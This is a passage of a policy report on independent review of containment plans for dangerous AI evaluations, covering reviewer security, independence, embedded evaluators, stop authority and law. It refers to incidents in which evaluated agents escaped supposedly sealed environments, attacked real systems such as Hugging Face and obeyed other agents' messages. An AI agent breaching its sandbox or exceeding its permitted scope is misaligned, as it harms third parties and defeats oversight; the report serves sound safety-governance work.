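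Hurel and colleagues nevertheless argue against blanket restrictions and recommend controls that match each risk. Applied to the hypothetical test, their controls might work as follows:

- Before getting access, the reviewers pass a background check and an assessment of their own security.
- They read the files in an environment that does not allow exports.
- They log in with hardware security keys, and the company records every session.
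- Their accounts expire automatically when the live check ends.
- Their contract obliges them to report any breach and destroy their notes.

The team can also remove all passwords and keys from the files, since reviewers need to know what each account can do but not how to log in. These controls are easier to enforce when reviewers work on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues cite the ECB's bank inspectors, who work in a lockable room with read-only access to the relevant systems.

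Banks already share comparable secrets in attack plans that describe expected routes into systems the financial sector depends on. The DORA rules restrict information about a test to people who need to know, and they use a code name where possible. The authority can also ask for later reports to leave out sensitive details so that it doesn't have to store them.

There are many of these controls, but the evidence for them is limited. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and their work covers access to models, not containment plans. Nobody has measured how many leaks the controls prevent.

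The added risk is probably small, however. If 30 employees and contractors already know the plan, adding three reviewers increases the number of people who could leak it by a tenth. Much of the plan also loses its value once the test is over and the team has cancelled the credentials, although details of services shared with other tests remain worth protecting. Secrecy gives little protection against the agent, which can explore its surroundings, so reviewers should ask for a better barrier wherever one works only while it is secret.

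Details of unrepaired flaws need more protection than the rest of the plan. If the reviewers find an open route that other tests share, they should tell only the people who can close it or stop those tests, and leave the details out of any wider report until the repair has passed a second check.

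## How independent the reviewers must be

Reviewers with the right skills and full access may still approve a dangerous plan if they would lose something by refusing it. A contractor might lose a client, and a non-profit might lose access to the models it studies. Reviewers are independent if they can refuse a plan without such a loss and their refusal has an effect.

### Seven questions about a reviewer

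Almost any reviewer can claim to be independent, so it helps to ask questions an outsider could answer from a contract or public record.

- Who appoints the reviewers? A company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Suppose three firms each have a 50% chance of refusing a borderline plan and decide independently. A company that can ask them one after another will get an approval 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.
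- Who pays them? A fixed fee, paid in advance, gives them less reason to approve than a fee that depends on the result.
- Who can dismiss them? Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls decisions about frontier AI, use this question to test whether a company has captured its supervisor. They also ask who pays the supervisor's pension.
- What other business do they have with the organisation? This can matter more than the fee. Suppose a contractor earns $100,000 from a review and $5 million from other work for the same client. If refusing the plan adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing that work, the expected cost is $250,000.
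- Did they help design the test? People easily overlook faults in their own work.
- May they publish their decision and reasons? If not, a company can ignore an objection without anyone outside knowing.
- Can they refuse a start? If not, they are advisers.

The table gives typical answers for the four kinds of reviewer. A contract or a law can change several of them.

| Question | Internal team in another reporting line | Paid contractor | Peer evaluator | Public body |
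|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The organisation | The organisation | Usually the organisation | The government |
| Who pays? | The organisation | The organisation | Often donors | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
| Who can dismiss? | Senior management | The organisation, by not renewing the contract | The organisation, by withdrawing access | The government |
| Other business? | Careers, and perhaps shares | Often consulting or software sales | Free use of models, joint research | The government may buy the company's products |
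| Helped design the test? | Possibly, through shared infrastructure | Possibly, through earlier advice | Possibly, through shared methods | Possibly, through security advice |
| May publish? | Rarely | If the contract allows it | Often, with redactions | Usually, within secrecy rules |
| Can refuse a start? | Yes, until management overrules it | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it | If a law or contract allows it |

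An internal team can act fastest, as AISI's staff did when they stopped all the runs in July. But the executives who want the results also control the team's careers. A company cannot dismiss a public body. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on AI companies for some of their operations and, in some cases, for investment returns and taxes.

Peer evaluators can be financially independent and still have close ties to AI companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it gets from AI companies give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It takes no other payment from the companies, but it shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close friends, partners or similar personal ties at the companies. Robin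 Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards that include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Long cooling-off periods would further shrink a field that NPR's sources put at a few dozen organisations worldwide. A single pre-test review might need only a narrower rule that excludes anyone who recently worked for the evaluation team or its contractor, or who is close to someone who works for either.

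### Biosafety committees

For decades, biologists have used outside reviewers to approve experiments. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that genetic engineers halted some of their own work in the 1970s, wrote safety rules and then resumed. In the United States, National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines require institutions to have a biosafety committee if they receive NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The committee must approve many experiments before they start. A few of the riskiest also need NIH approval. For certain less hazardous experiments, researchers only have to notify the committee when they begin.

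The committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other connection with the institution, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not help approve a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

A review panel could represent the likely victims of an AI evaluation, since the evaluation has no surrounding neighbourhood. It could include someone from a code-sharing platform or a network operator, who would know what an escaped agent could do to their users.

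The biosafety model has two weaknesses that an AI scheme could easily copy. The institution appoints the whole committee, and its two outside members can be outvoted every time. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes and reported that some seldom or never met. A laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in 2006, but the university did not report the infection until 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. Federal officials suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the university later paid $1 million.

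Both examples show that an institution can have a review committee without outsiders being able to tell whether it works. Neither shows how often committees approve experiments they should refuse, and the Texas A&M case was mainly a failure to report an infection. Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to publish their committee meeting minutes. An AI panel could publish its minutes after each test, and could approve a plan only if at least one outside member votes for it.

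### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

The main dispute about independence in 2026 was over embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They assess models and company practices and do not approve individual tests, but the dispute raised nearly all of the same questions about independence as reviewing evaluation plans does.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly but wanted pooled or government funding in the long term, according to The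 Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic and Accenture already did business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies would have a joint business group to sell Claude to other companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation deal did not address the potential conflict of interest.

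On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. They set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

Under these conditions, a company may pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. But the joint business group conflicts with the letter, because if Faculty's staff published something damaging about Claude, their colleagues in that group would have a harder time selling it.

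Anthropic's own criteria, set out in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. This test is weaker than the researchers' test, because a firm of Accenture's size can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it. The stricter test makes more sense for a pre-test review, since a reviewer's other business with the developer can influence a decision long before losing that business would threaten the reviewer's survival.

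In Accenture's favour, it can probably hire and train evaluators faster than a small non-profit. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* also reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers. Having more clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one developer, though it would rely more on the industry as a whole.

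Reviewers who refuse the companies' money can still have their independence questioned. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR now has six employees inside Anthropic, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A similar barrier between Faculty and the joint business group would help, but both would still belong to the same company.

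### Who decides what reviewers may publish

Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". In The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worry about trade secrets, some of which are also evidence about risk.

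METR got better terms ten days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

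A developer's edits to an evaluator's report can be hard to judge, even when the evaluator agrees to them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said their main conclusions remained, but readers can't check this without the earlier draft.

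OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's six-person team can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

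That rule would cause problems in a pre-test review if it also limited what reviewers could consider. If an engineer mentions that a firewall rule is temporary, the reviewers should be able to refuse the plan for that reason, even if they may not publish the remark. They can delay publishing technical details until after the test. But if management overrides a refusal, the reviewers should be free to announce the override immediately, because the people at risk would otherwise find out too late.

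### A pooled fund and an outside stop authority

None of these agreements, as publicly described, lets an outsider stop a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues noticed the same gap in the companies' September plans. They proposed that each laboratory have an independent internal team, which they call a supervisor, with access like an employee's, outside funding and the power to halt certain actions.

All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would directly pay the people who scrutinise it. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. The person with stop authority would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. They could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set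 amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar escalation process for embedded evaluators, but do not recommend giving the evaluators themselves the power to stop anything. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nothing else worked.

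The list of three actions should change so that stop authority covers the start of any high-risk evaluation, including one the team describes as offline. A rule about letting agents out of a sandbox would not have stopped Irregular's exercises, because everyone involved believed the agents were sealed in.

A pooled fund weakens the link between one company and its reviewer, but the industry still pays. If all the contributors found the reviewers too strict, they could cut the budget together. The term sheet in *Who Can Say No?* tries to prevent this by limiting any one contributor to 20% of the money and requiring two years' funding in advance. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only laboratories to join, they could provide at most 40%, and investors would have to supply the rest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model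 Forum set up a similar fund. That would probably be quicker, but the Forum is the companies' own association, so it would have to give up control of the fund before the fund could count as independent.

An outside stop authority faces more serious objections. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company might withdraw just when a stop would hurt it most. Reviewers who stop tests too readily would block safe ones, and safeguards might then rest on worse measurements. Reviewers may also fail to use their power. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

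The proposal is also unclear about who would have the final say. The supervisor would need the independent body to extend an emergency stop, but under the term sheet, that body judges companies' published answers and cannot stop anything. The paper's 50 historical examples, from referees to bank auditors, don't settle such questions, and its authors present them as illustrations, not as evidence that the scheme would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

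These objections apply less strongly to tests than to training or releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want stops on training and releases to take effect only once several laboratories have signed up, because a company that stopped alone could lose years of work to its rivals. Refusing the hypothetical 72-hour test until the team removes an open package service might delay it by a few days, a risk one company could accept without waiting for the others.

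Authority to block a test would also strengthen the reviewers' bargaining position. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra and then gave it four, although 20 are often necessary according to the evaluators' standard. OpenAI could release the model whether or not SecureBio had finished. If a test cannot start without the reviewers' approval, the company has a reason to give them the time and files they need.

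A company could set up a modest version of independent review now. It would pay the reviewers' fees a year in advance into an account it does not control, let an outside body draw the reviewers from a list of qualified people, and agree in the contract not to start a high-risk evaluation without their approval. The company could still break the contract, but it would have to do so knowingly, and the reviewers could tell the public.

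### Who reviews the evaluators

AISI and Irregular were both running evaluations when agents reached real systems, so their plans need review as much as a company's do. However, it is harder to find a reviewer for their plans who has no stake in the outcome.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped rebuild the security of AISI's tests, so a cyber agency from another country, such as the Australian Signals Directorate, would be a better reviewer of tests that use the new controls. Irregular's clients have a different problem because they want its results. Since several of them used the same environment, they could share the cost of one review by a reviewer that no single client chose, and all receive the findings.

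METR is the obvious peer reviewer, but it is already involved in the reviews of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and it has evaluation agreements with both companies. If AISI then reviewed METR's test plans, they would be judging each other's work. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

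Mutual review has some value, because competitors have some incentive to find each other's faults. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, and that OpenAI found Claude models did less well at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's training.

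However, both companies also relaxed some safeguards around the models because these would have interfered with the tests. Each would probably have considered this normal in the other's plan, just as evaluators once considered open internet access normal. At least one reviewer should therefore come from a field outside AI evaluation, such as network security or incident response.

A larger pool of reviewing organisations would reduce the temptation to trade favours. Suppose each organisation's reviewer is drawn at random from the others, and METR reviews AISI. With three organisations, the chance that AISI also reviews METR is 50%. With 24, it is about 4%. The field may have that many organisations, but far fewer can review the containment of a cyber test. Over several years, the members of a small group will end up reviewing one another. Mutual review among three or four organisations is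 a useful extra check, but it should not count as independent approval.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for organisations it would oversee, including METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal would limit their own employers as well as increase demand for those employers' services.

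Someone would then have to check that body too. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is no final checker. Planted faults can reduce this problem, because a person who hides an open route in a test environment can count how many reviewers find it without being a better reviewer than any of them. If METR and a bank's security team both searched the same environment, the public could compare their results without relying on either organisation's reputation.

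### Does outside approval weaken responsibility?

An evaluation team that expects someone else to find its mistakes may look for them less carefully. It may also feel that reviewers who approved its plan share the blame. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the responsibility on each company, and ITPro quotes him as saying that a company should not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, but that is a promise about its own future conduct.

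There is no direct evidence of how outside approval affects AI evaluation teams, but we can work out how careless a team would have to become before a review did more harm than good. Suppose a team working alone misses 10% of the serious faults in its plans, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. If the team relaxes because it expects a review, and misses 25%, together they miss 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, the same as with no review.

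With good reviewers, the team's miss rate would therefore have to rise to two and a half times its former level before the review became harmful. With reviewers who find only 20% of the remaining faults, a rise from 10% to 12.5% would be enough, so the objection is strongest when the review is weak and everyone trusts it.

Reviewers can also rely too much on the team. After the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two crashes killed 346 people. In an AI evaluation, the reviewers might accept the team's test of the firewall while the team assumes the reviewers will repeat it. The contract should require both groups to run the test and keep separate records.

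The decision to start should stay with a named person in the evaluation team, since the reviewers' approval only permits a start. That person would sign the safety case before the reviewers see it and again before the first run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and what happened afterwards. They would judge the person's decision-making as well as the result, because people who fear blame for every bad outcome learn to avoid difficult cases, like surgeons who turn away the sickest patients to protect their success rates.

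A company can also check whether its team is becoming careless. Reviewers would record every serious fault they find in a plan and whether the team's own checks should have caught it. If the first five plans contain two faults the team should have caught and the next five contain nine, the team may have started to leave the checking to the reviewers, although the later plans may also have been harder or the reviewers better at finding faults. The reviewers could then return any plan with an obvious fault without reviewing the rest, so that the team loses time by relying on them.

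## What laws, companies and institutes require so far

A contract or a law could make outside approval a condition for starting a test. As of December 2026, the closest example is Anthropic's rule for organisations that want to test its models with internet access. OpenAI has promised to review how it handles similar requests, and three American agencies have published advice that leaves an organisation's own leaders to decide whether to start a test. Most of the relevant laws and government plans cover company-wide policies, model releases or incident reporting.

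### Developers as gatekeepers for outside testers

When a contractor runs a test, the developer's staff are outside the evaluation team, and the developer can withhold the unfiltered model until it is satisfied with the plan. Anthropic uses this power when an evaluator wants internet access for a pre-release model, requiring that the two first check together that they can detect and stop out-of-scope runs. Anthropic leaves evaluators to verify sealed tests themselves, so the two would jointly examine a supposedly offline exercise like Irregular's less than an online one.

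On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its own approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and the process for reporting incidents. These topics correspond to most parts of a containment plan. But OpenAI did not commit to publishing new rules or to letting an independent reviewer refuse a test.

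OpenAI also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks. Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI, its client, planned to contribute. The paper could be useful to other evaluators because Irregular knows best how its own environment failed. But it would be advice from a company whose own tests went wrong, written with a client's help, and other evaluators would be free to ignore it.

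Even a strict developer is an imperfect judge of whether a test should go ahead, because it wants the results. OpenAI's August promise also applies only to third-party tests, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself.

### Company safety frameworks

A developer could commit to independent review of its evaluation plans in its safety framework, its public policy for managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

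The policies METR first compared, in August 2024, all used capability thresholds. These thresholds apply only after a test has shown what a model can do, so a company can follow them exactly and still run the test in a badly isolated environment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

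Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Containment plans would have a similar problem, because tests with open internet access were common in the field before July 2026. A company that compared its tests with its competitors' would have found nothing unusual.

The scores are limited evidence about testing. They measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and the frameworks predate the 2026 incidents. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. In that paper, "containment" means only security controls that prevent someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out, so a high score would not show that a company checks its test environments.

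The study does suggest that stronger oversight is feasible. On governance, which includes decision-making and audit, the median company scored 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest for any part of the frameworks, and companies could close much of it by copying one another.

### What the American agencies recommend

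The American practices of October 2026 apply to internal tests. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the practices were aimed particularly at agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. The agencies also want operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems, but would allow AI systems to do this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

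The practices call for a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts. National Law Review adds that one assessment can cover several runs. This makes sense for 40 identical runs, but a team could use the same assessment for a new model or network route unless it lists the changes that would invalidate it.

Outside auditors have a role in these practices, but senior leadership decides whether to start testing. A company could therefore follow the advice on who decides and still begin after auditors find a gap in its firewall, if its leaders judge the risk acceptable.

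The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. These policies may be implicit, which matters for a case like AISI's, where the prompt did not state every limit the team had in mind. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If the agencies had published these definitions earlier, evaluators could have used them to decide which warnings to share.

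The definition is harder to apply when agents take instructions from each other. If an agent follows instructions from an adversarial source, such as commands hidden in a web page, the agencies do not treat its actions as uninstructed. But in 2026, agents also acted on messages from other agents in the same evaluation. If those messages counted as adversarial instructions, a team could argue that the agents that obeyed them had not caused a control incident. Evaluators should agree before a test to record the whole chain of events as one incident if it began with an uninstructed action.

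Voluntary advice can still have legal effects. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that skipped the risk assessment would then have to explain why. But a court using that benchmark might accept approval from the company's own leadership as enough, so the advice could discourage careless tests without making outside approval normal.

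NIST plans more work on the subject. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, where organisations that develop and evaluate such agents would discuss incident response. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of this group gave feedback on the October document. The group would be well placed to draft a rule on outside approval, though its members would be restricting their own tests.

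### Guidance from institutes and industry

In a 12 October post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, AISI set out which technical practices it considers most urgent and how it planned to develop them with industry and others. AISI has tightened the rules for its own cyber tests since July, but it cannot impose them on companies.

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. If AISI reviewed containment plans on the same voluntary basis, a company or a foreign government could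 interrupt the reviews just as easily.

International guidance has focused on measurement. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of public AI institutes, guides third-party evaluators through their work in order, starting with the aims of an evaluation and the choice of tests. It specifically covers capability elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. Better elicitation gives developers more accurate results, but it makes containment more important because the agent performs closer to its limits.

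The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of emerging industry practice in testing for dangerous capabilities. The Forum describes it as a snapshot of a changing field. The survey can spread good practices, but evaluators are not required to follow it.

### How the law treats frameworks

The European Union and California both use companies' own frameworks in their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. The code also calls for independent evaluators, but they would assess models, not approve test environments built by others.

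California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployments as well as released models. A short sandbox test may not count as a deployment, since a company might reserve that word for models its staff use in daily work.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company wrote "no high-risk evaluation starts without the written approval of an outside reviewer" into its framework, it could be fined for starting one without approval. A company that wrote "we may consult outside experts as appropriate" would be much harder to fine. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Legislators could remove the incentive to be vague by writing the approval requirement into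 the law.

### Government testing and new legislation

The American government also assesses models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

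The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The same centres could plausibly review companies' containment plans. They would be less independent when reviewing the government's own cyber tests, because the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, funds several of them.

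The civilian centre that helped write the October practices has little capacity for such work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If each review took 30 working days, as in the schedule for the hypothetical test, and a reviewer cost $1,500 a day (an invented rate), one review would cost $45,000 and a hundred would use 45% of the centre's budget. The centre could not review plans in large numbers without more money.

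Britain's plans deal mainly with what happens after something goes wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government intends to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. Such reports would help pre-test reviewers learn how earlier tests failed, but would not give anyone the right to see a plan before testing starts.

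Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of bipartisan support in the new US Congress for mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches". He expects a strong standalone AI bill to be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so even if they all agreed, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster (60 votes) and 11 to override a veto (67 votes). A narrow requirement for outside approval of dangerous tests might attract more support than a general limit on AI development, but nobody has tested that in a vote.

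### The burden on small evaluators

Any approval requirement would be hardest for small evaluators to meet, because much of what secure testing requires is the same whether an organisation runs four tests a year or forty. For example, to fill the 18 monitoring shifts of the hypothetical test, all six members of a six-person organisation would have to work a shift on each of the three days, leaving nobody for other work. An organisation of 60 could fill the shifts with less than a third of its staff.

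The environment is another fixed cost. Suppose a well-isolated range with its own monitors costs $600,000 a year to maintain.

| Who pays for the range | Tests a year | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| One large evaluator | 40 | $15,000 |
| One small evaluator | 4 | $150,000 |
| Six small evaluators together | 24 | $25,000 |

The figures are invented, but if the real difference is similar, small evaluators that cannot share the cost may stop running dangerous tests. That would leave the tests to developers and a few large organisations, and further reduce the number of independent experts, which is already too small. Hurel and colleagues warn against letting security concerns hinder evaluations that matter for safety.

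Sharing software is the easiest way to reduce costs. AISI has published an engineering playbook, with links to open-source code, for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation building a test platform from scratch. Users can adopt one component or follow the whole design. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI's testing framework, Inspect, to become the industry standard. They say this would significantly lower costs for new firms but would need sustained government support. Even with free software, someone must still pay for night staff and for checks that small teams have configured it correctly.

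They also suggest that AISI help define what Britain needs from evaluators in sensitive areas, and that the national accreditation body then certify firms that meet those requirements. A certificate could save a small firm from having to prove its competence to every new client. Individual tests would still need review, because a certified firm can leave a connection open.

A public institute could go further and host a sealed range, with monitors and staff on call, where small evaluators bring their own tasks. Reviewers could then examine the shared parts once and focus on what is new in each test. But one fault would affect every user, as it did when several developers relied on Irregular's environment. A shared range would therefore need a stricter review than a private one, a live check before each user's test, and a duty to warn all users as soon as one finds a gap.
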